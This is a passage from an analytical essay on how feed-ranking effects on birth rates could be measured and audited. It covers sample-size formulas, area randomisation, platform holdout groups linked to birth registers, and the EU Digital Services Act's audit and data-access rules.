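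Births can rise considerably when a policy removes an obstacle for people who already want a child. When American states required insurers to cover infertility treatment, first births among white women over 35 rose by 32%, according to one study that Bergsvik and colleagues review. Another study of the same laws found no effect on completed family size, perhaps because some women waited longer to start. A feed could remove an obstacle of this kind by telling people about treatment or about how fertility declines with age, but it can't pay for the treatment.

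There is also less room to lower births than there used to be. The American teenage birth rate fell by 70% between 2007 and 2024, so there are now far fewer of the unplanned births that information could most easily prevent. Women aged 25 to 34 now account for 57% of the total fertility rate. To reduce American births by several percent, a feed would have to influence women in this group, many of whom are trying to have a child.

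Almost all the media estimates behind *e* measure falls in births. The main exception is German broadband, which probably raised births by letting mothers earn money at home. The range of 0.25% to 5% is therefore a better guide to how much a discouraging feed could lower births than to how much an encouraging one could raise them.

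## How effects on births could be measured and audited

An experiment that changes a feed and then counts births would have to be enormous, because few women have a baby in any given year and the likely effect is small. Among American women aged 20 to 34, about 8% do. Suppose a platform divides such women at random into two equal groups and changes the ranking for one of them. The number it needs in each group is approximately

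*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the yearly chance of a birth and *d* is the difference the study should be able to detect. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of finding a real difference of size *d*. If births fall by 5%, from 8% of women to 7.6%, *d* is 0.004. The study then needs 2 × 7.84 × 0.0736 / 0.000016, or about 72,000 women per group.

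Because *d* is squared, detecting small effects requires very large samples. Detecting a 1% change takes about 1.8 million women per group, and detecting a 0.25% change takes about 29 million. Plausible effects of ranking on American births run from 0.25% to 5%. Detecting an effect at the bottom of that range would take about 58 million women across both groups, but the United States has only about 33 million women aged 20 to 34. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge had 9,386 participants. Even if they had all been women of these ages in two equal groups, the study could reliably have detected only a change in births of at least about 20%.

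Following each woman for five years instead of one gives five yearly chances of a birth, so the number of women required falls to roughly a fifth, provided the effect starts at once and lasts. If only half of the women in the treated group use the app enough for the new ranking to matter, the average effect halves and the required number quadruples.

### Why researchers would randomise whole areas

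An experiment that randomises individuals would miss part of any effect that spreads when people copy each other, because people in the comparison group copy too. Feeds add to this problem because users of one version see what users of the other share. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) studied a random 1% of users, whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016. Those users still saw posts that their friends had found through the ranked feed and shared. Huszár and colleagues expect that this made their estimates too small.

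On a dating app, an experiment can instead overstate the effect. Suppose a new ranking leads to ten more marriages among the women who get it, but eight of the husbands would otherwise have married women in the comparison group. The experiment would show a difference of 18 marriages, although the ranking added only two.

The usual solution is to give everyone in an area the same ranking and randomise the areas. But women in one area share a housing market, a job market and many habits, so a further woman from the same area adds less information than a woman from elsewhere. The required sample grows by a factor of

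1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the number of women per area and ρ, the intra-cluster correlation, is the share of all the variation in births that comes from differences between areas. With 10,000 women per area and a ρ of only 0.0005, the factor is 1 + 9,999 × 0.0005, or 6. A ρ of that size would arise if the areas' yearly birth rates typically differed from the 8% average by about 0.6 percentage points.

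| Change in births | Women per group, randomising individuals | Women per group, randomising areas | Areas per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72,000 | 430,000 | 43 |
| 1% | 1.8 million | 11 million | 1,080 |
| 0.25% | 29 million | 173 million | 17,300 |

Researchers can recover much of this loss by adjusting for each area's earlier birth rate. If earlier rates account for four fifths of the differences between areas, ρ falls to 0.0001 and the factor to 2. Detecting a 1% change would then take about 3.6 million women per group, which is still more than most countries could supply. Some influence would also spread between areas, because people have friends elsewhere. Using larger areas would reduce this spread but leave fewer areas to randomise.

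### Holdout groups linked to birth records

Some platforms already keep the kind of comparison group that such a study needs. By 2020, Twitter's chronological-feed group included nearly 2 million daily active accounts. Since 2013, Facebook has withheld ads from a random 0.5% of its nearly 3 billion users, according to Stanford HAI's *Social media ads may not influence user satisfaction*. Collis's presentation *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* explains that the company runs thousands of experiments every day and uses a holdout group to measure their combined longer-term effect.

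Facebook has kept a random group of users from seeing advertisements for more than nine years. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) used this group to test whether advertisements make people value Facebook less, and found no significant difference among 53,083 users. The group wasn't designed to study family life, and linking it to births would mainly measure the effect of advertisements. But it shows that a company can maintain a random group for long enough to distinguish many delayed births from births that never happen.

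A national statistics office could link a holdout group to births without revealing much to anyone. The platform would send the office a list of account holders and each person's group, but nothing about what they read. The office would match the list to its registers of births and marriages, delete the names and publish only totals for each group, so the platform would never learn who had a baby. Some accounts wouldn't match, because people use false names or have several accounts. Losing these accounts would shrink the sample but wouldn't bias the comparison, as long as the office matched people on details they gave before the platform assigned them to a group.

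However, the countries with the best registers tend to be small. In a country with a million women aged 20 to 34, a 0.5% holdout would include at most 5,000 of them. With a holdout that size, a one-year study could reliably detect only changes in births of about 13% or more. Splitting all million women in half would lower that threshold to 1.9%, but half of them would have to stay on the old ranking.

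A long holdout also measures the combined effect of everything the company did. Twitter used the differences between its two groups to improve the ranked feed, so the feed kept changing. If births had differed between the groups, researchers could not have told which version of the ranking was responsible.

Many women would object to anyone linking their social media account to their pregnancies, however carefully it was done. Asking for consent would address this, but fewer people would take part, and they may not resemble other users. A platform could ask for consent before assigning people to groups, which would keep the comparison fair among those who agreed.

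### Launches, outages and bans

A company launching a new ranking could release it first in randomly chosen areas. Researchers would then need only ordinary birth statistics by area, which would also capture any effect on people who copy their neighbours. The main difficulty is time. If the remaining areas get the new ranking after six months, researchers can make a clean comparison only for babies conceived in those six months, and a company may not want to wait even that long.

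Researchers can study past events without running an experiment, but they usually learn less from them. A one-day outage affects about one in 365 of a year's conceptions, and couples can make up for the difference soon afterward. A ban lasts longer. India banned TikTok in June 2020, when the app had around 200 million users there, but the ban covered the whole country at once, during the pandemic, and many users moved to similar feeds on Instagram and YouTube. Researchers could compare places where TikTok had been more and less popular, as Kearney and Levine did with MTV, but they would face the same doubts about parallel trends.

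Kahn-Lang and Lang warn that, in any such comparison, the usual margins of error are wrong if researchers test the earlier trends first and choose their model based on the result.

An American legal settlement may allow another test. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) reports that Meta has agreed, subject to court approval, to default time limits and restrictions on late-night use for teenagers. Researchers could compare teenagers who have the limits with people slightly too old for them. However, only about 1.3% of American women aged 15 to 19 have a baby each year, so detecting a 5% change in that rate would take about 490,000 people per group. The result would also mostly reflect time spent on the apps, not how they order posts.

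Bans and outages remove access to a platform along with its ranking, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. A launch that changes only the ranking is better evidence of the ranking's effect. Companies make such launches constantly, but outsiders seldom know when they happened or who was affected.

### Early signs of a change

Researchers could get results sooner by measuring changes that tend to come before a birth, such as living with a partner. Suppose that just over half of women aged 20 to 34 live with a partner, and that 12% of those women have a baby in a given year, compared with 3% of the others. If a ranking change lowers the share living with a partner by 2 percentage points, the share having a baby that year should fall by 0.18 percentage points (2% of the 9-point difference), a relative drop of about 2%. Detecting the change in partnering takes about 10,000 women per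 group, compared with about 357,000 to detect the change in births directly.

The saving depends on assuming that the women who lost or never found a partner were as likely as others to have children. If most of them didn't want children, births would hardly change. Tinder raised the number of sexual partners among American students but not the share in a relationship, which illustrates the risk of choosing the wrong indicator.

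Contraceptive use is more closely linked to births, but converting a change in use into a number of births is still uncertain, as the very different estimates for the radio campaign in Burkina Faso showed. Time spent with other people is less closely linked, because socialising seldom leads to a child. Intended family size is easy to ask about, but it can stay the same while behaviour changes, as it did in that campaign.

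Early signs are therefore most useful for deciding which ranking changes deserve a large study. They would be more useful if researchers could later find out whether the same people had children and check how well each sign had predicted births.

### Auditing what people see

An exposure audit measures which items a system shows to whom. It cannot measure how those items affect people, but it is far cheaper than counting births and can rule out some explanations. If a ranked feed shows young women the same mix of family posts as a chronological one, the ranking is unlikely to affect births by changing how they see family life. It could still affect births by keeping them online for longer.

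Many audits use test accounts, which researchers run according to a script. In 2024, Catherine Baker, Debbie Ging and Maja Brandt Andreasen of Dublin City University ran ten accounts posing as teenage boys, five on TikTok and five on YouTube Shorts. All ten received anti-feminist or other extreme content within 23 minutes. After two to three hours of viewing, 76% of the videos recommended on TikTok and 78% of those on YouTube Shorts were toxic, most about masculinity or against feminism.

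These results show what the systems offer a viewer who keeps watching such videos when they appear, not what a typical boy sees, since many would scroll past. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes this as a common criticism of automated audits, because rankings partly reflect users' past choices. An audit of content about parenthood could use the same method, with accounts posing as childless 28-year-old women, but would have the same weakness.

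Data from real users avoid this problem. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared the ranked and chronological Twitter timelines of the same people, so their tastes were identical in both. For each account, the study subtracted the number of its posts in the chronological timelines from the number in the ranked ones. Elon Musk's account gained more than any other, by a wide margin. The calculation covers all his posts, not only those about birth rates, and their popularity may explain part of the gain. Like the experiment that switched X's ranking off, this method can miss the ranked feed's earlier influence on whom people follow.

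With a platform's own records, researchers can study far more people. Huszár and colleagues counted a post as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. They then calculated

amplification = (share of ranked-feed users who saw a post from the set ÷ share of chronological users who did) − 1

If 30% of women on a ranked feed see at least one post about regretting motherhood on a given day, compared with 20% on a chronological feed, the amplification is 50%. In Britain, Huszár and colleagues found amplification of 176% for posts by Conservative legislators and 112% for posts by Labour legislators. But when they calculated amplification for each politician separately, they found no link with party. The group and individual results can differ because politicians' audiences overlap. An audit of posts about parenthood could also reach different conclusions depending on whether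 it measured all family posts together or each creator separately.

An audit's results also depend on how content is labelled. Huszár and colleagues used two published ratings of political bias in the news and found unusually low amplification of left-leaning sources with only one of them. Posts about family life are even harder to label, because a video about nursery fees might discourage one viewer from having a child and help another plan for one. Auditors should therefore have several people label the same posts, including parents and people who don't want children, and report how often the labellers disagree.

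The data that platforms give researchers may also differ from what users see. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) summarises evidence of such differences, and notes that platforms decide which formats, account types and historical records to include. Access has shrunk too. Boutopoulou reports that X ended free access to its data for academics in 2023 and that Meta closed its CrowdTangle tool a year later.

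### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives outsiders some of the strongest rights to examine recommender systems. Its strictest rules apply to services used each month by at least 10% of the EU's population, about 45 million people. These include the services of Meta, X, Google and TikTok and, since August 2026, ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). No dating app appears to be on the list, so the strictest rules don't cover the systems that rank possible partners.

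Article 34, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, requires each of these companies to assess "systemic risks" from its service at least once a year, and before it introduces features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The company must consider how its recommender system affects each risk. Article 35 requires it to take measures to reduce the risks, which may include testing and changing the recommender system.

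Article 37 requires a yearly audit at the company's expense. The auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and its fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gives a verdict of positive, positive with comments or negative, and the company has a month to respond in writing to any verdict other than positive. The EU's detailed rules require a high but not absolute level of confidence that the audit has missed nothing important.

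These audits check whether a company has met its legal duties, but they don't estimate how its ranking affects users' lives. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, find that child safety and generative AI dominate this year's documents, and point out that they don't address whether companies keep people safe. An auditor can still disagree with a company. FTI Consulting rejected Pornhub's reasons for refusing to verify ages across its site and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

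Article 40, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, matters most for a study of births. To get a platform's data, researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. They must also show that they need the data to study a systemic risk in the EU or a measure against one. A platform can ask for changes to a request if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing them would seriously endanger security or trade secrets.

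*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) explains what data researchers can request from platforms. Its examples include records of what individual users saw, the data used to personalise recommendations and the results of experiments comparing versions of a feature. It also foresees researchers combining platform data with other sources, which could include birth registers if national law allows it. But the right of access covers only existing data, so researchers can't use it to make a platform run a new experiment or keep a holdout group.

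The system has produced very little so far. National regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that no researcher had obtained access at that time. Regulators had still approved none of the applications in mid-September, according to Bruns's notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) on a talk by the researcher Katrin Weller.

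In *If at first you don’t succeed*, Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi (2026) describe applying for TikTok data to study paid political content in Romania's 2024 election. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, and were rejected nearly four months later on five of seven criteria. They failed to prove that they were university researchers because their documents were in a language the Irish regulator couldn't accept. They advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start. Their topic was an election, which the law mentions explicitly. An application to link feeds with births would involve much more sensitive data and a much less obvious risk.

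### Whether a change in births is a harm

Article 34 doesn't mention birth rates. It lists illegal content and negative effects on fundamental rights, on elections and public security, and on public health, minors, gender-based violence and people's physical and mental well-being. CELE's *Data Access for Researchers* predicts that researchers will interpret these categories creatively, since their requests have to fit one. Disinformation is a precedent. It isn't on the list either, but *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* reports a strong consensus that it is one of the main systemic risks.

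Some ways ranking could affect births fit Article 34's list of risks fairly well. False claims about contraception that lead to unwanted pregnancies would concern public health, and pregnancies among girls under 18 would also concern the protection of minors. Article 34 also covers fundamental rights, including respect for private and family life. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects the right to marry and found a family. Article 34 doesn't name that right, but the rights it names are only examples. A platform that secretly steered people towards or away from having children might interfere with both rights.

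A fall in total births fits much less well, because the law concerns *negative* effects and a fall can leave people better or worse off. Births would fall if a feed helped teenagers avoid pregnancies they didn't want, which most people would call a benefit, but they might fall by the same amount if a feed kept couples from having a child they wanted. A better test is whether people end up further from the family they want, for example because they have unintended pregnancies or fewer children than they hoped for. This test is still imperfect, because a feed could also change what people want.

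The platform decides first what counts as a risk, because it writes the assessment. The auditor can object, and the European Commission can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, though the company can challenge the fine in court. The regulator in the country where the platform is based, usually Ireland, decides whether researchers get access to data. None of these bodies has a particular mandate to decide what Europe's birth rate should be.

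The EU's board of national regulators could use its yearly report to raise a new risk. The first report covered topics such as illegal content, dangerous products, harm to minors and addictive use, according to UKE's *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks*. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) argues that the board should examine the companies' own assessments more critically and make more use of independent research.

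Privacy law might also apply. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) state that showing someone particular content may count as an automated "decision" about that person, notably if it can have serious consequences. Having or not having a child is a serious consequence. But if ranking changes births by 1%, it would be nearly impossible to show that the ranking made the difference for any particular woman.

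### A proposed audit

A credible audit would start before the platform changes its ranking. Suppose a company wants to launch a new feed ranking throughout a large country. An independent team would select 180 areas, each with about 10,000 women aged 20 to 34, and randomly choose 90 to get the new ranking at once. The other 90 would keep the old ranking for two years. If earlier birth rates account for four fifths of the variation between areas, one year of births would be enough to detect a 2% change in the birth rate.

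The company would also keep a random 2% of users on the old ranking for ten years. In a country with 3 million women aged 20 to 34, that group would include up to 60,000 of them. If the national statistics office linked the group to birth records, the team could detect a lasting change in births of a little over 1%. This comparison would miss part of the effect because users influence each other, but the comparison between areas would include that influence. Following the group for ten years would also show whether any missing births were only delayed.

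Before the launch, the team would publish its plan and its analysis code. The main outcome would be births per 1,000 women aged 20 to 34 between 10 and 33 months after the launch. Naming one main outcome prevents the team from testing dozens and reporting the one that happened to change. Other outcomes would include first births, marriages, divorces and births over ten years. A survey would ask women in each group about time with others, partners, contraception, unintended pregnancies and the number of children they want. It would need more than 10,000 women in each group because women in the same area tend to be similar.

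Alongside this, an exposure audit would use the platform's records to measure time spent and the share of posts about family life. Without it, a finding of no effect would be hard to interpret, because the new ranking might have shown people the same posts as the old one.

The team would also check outcomes that the ranking can't have affected. Babies born in the first six months after the launch come from pregnancies that were already well advanced, so their number should be the same in both groups. The number of births in the two years before the launch should also be the same. Dowd proposed similar checks for the iPhone study. If a check failed, the team would look for errors in the assignment or the matching before interpreting the main result.

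The plan would set out in advance how to interpret each result, with 2% as the smallest change that matters. If the 95% confidence interval lay entirely above +2% or entirely below −2%, the team would report an effect large enough to matter. If it lay entirely between −2% and +2%, the team would report that it had ruled out an effect that large. If it crossed either limit, the team would report that it could not tell whether the effect was large enough to matter. With just enough data for an 80% chance of detecting a 2% change, the team would rule out an effect that large only about 60% of the time, even if the ranking had no effect at all. To reassure people, the team would therefore need data from more areas or more years.

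The team would publish the results by a fixed date, whatever they were. The company could check the report for errors and confidential information but couldn't block it. Only totals would leave the statistics office, and areas with very few births would be combined so that nobody could identify a mother.

The same results could help someone steer births. A government that wanted more children could pick whichever ranking led to the most births, much as Twitter used its holdout to improve its feed. The agreement should forbid the company and the government from using birth data to tune the ranking, and an independent body should hold the data. The Digital Services Act does not clearly oblige any platform to run such an experiment, so the first would probably need a volunteer company.
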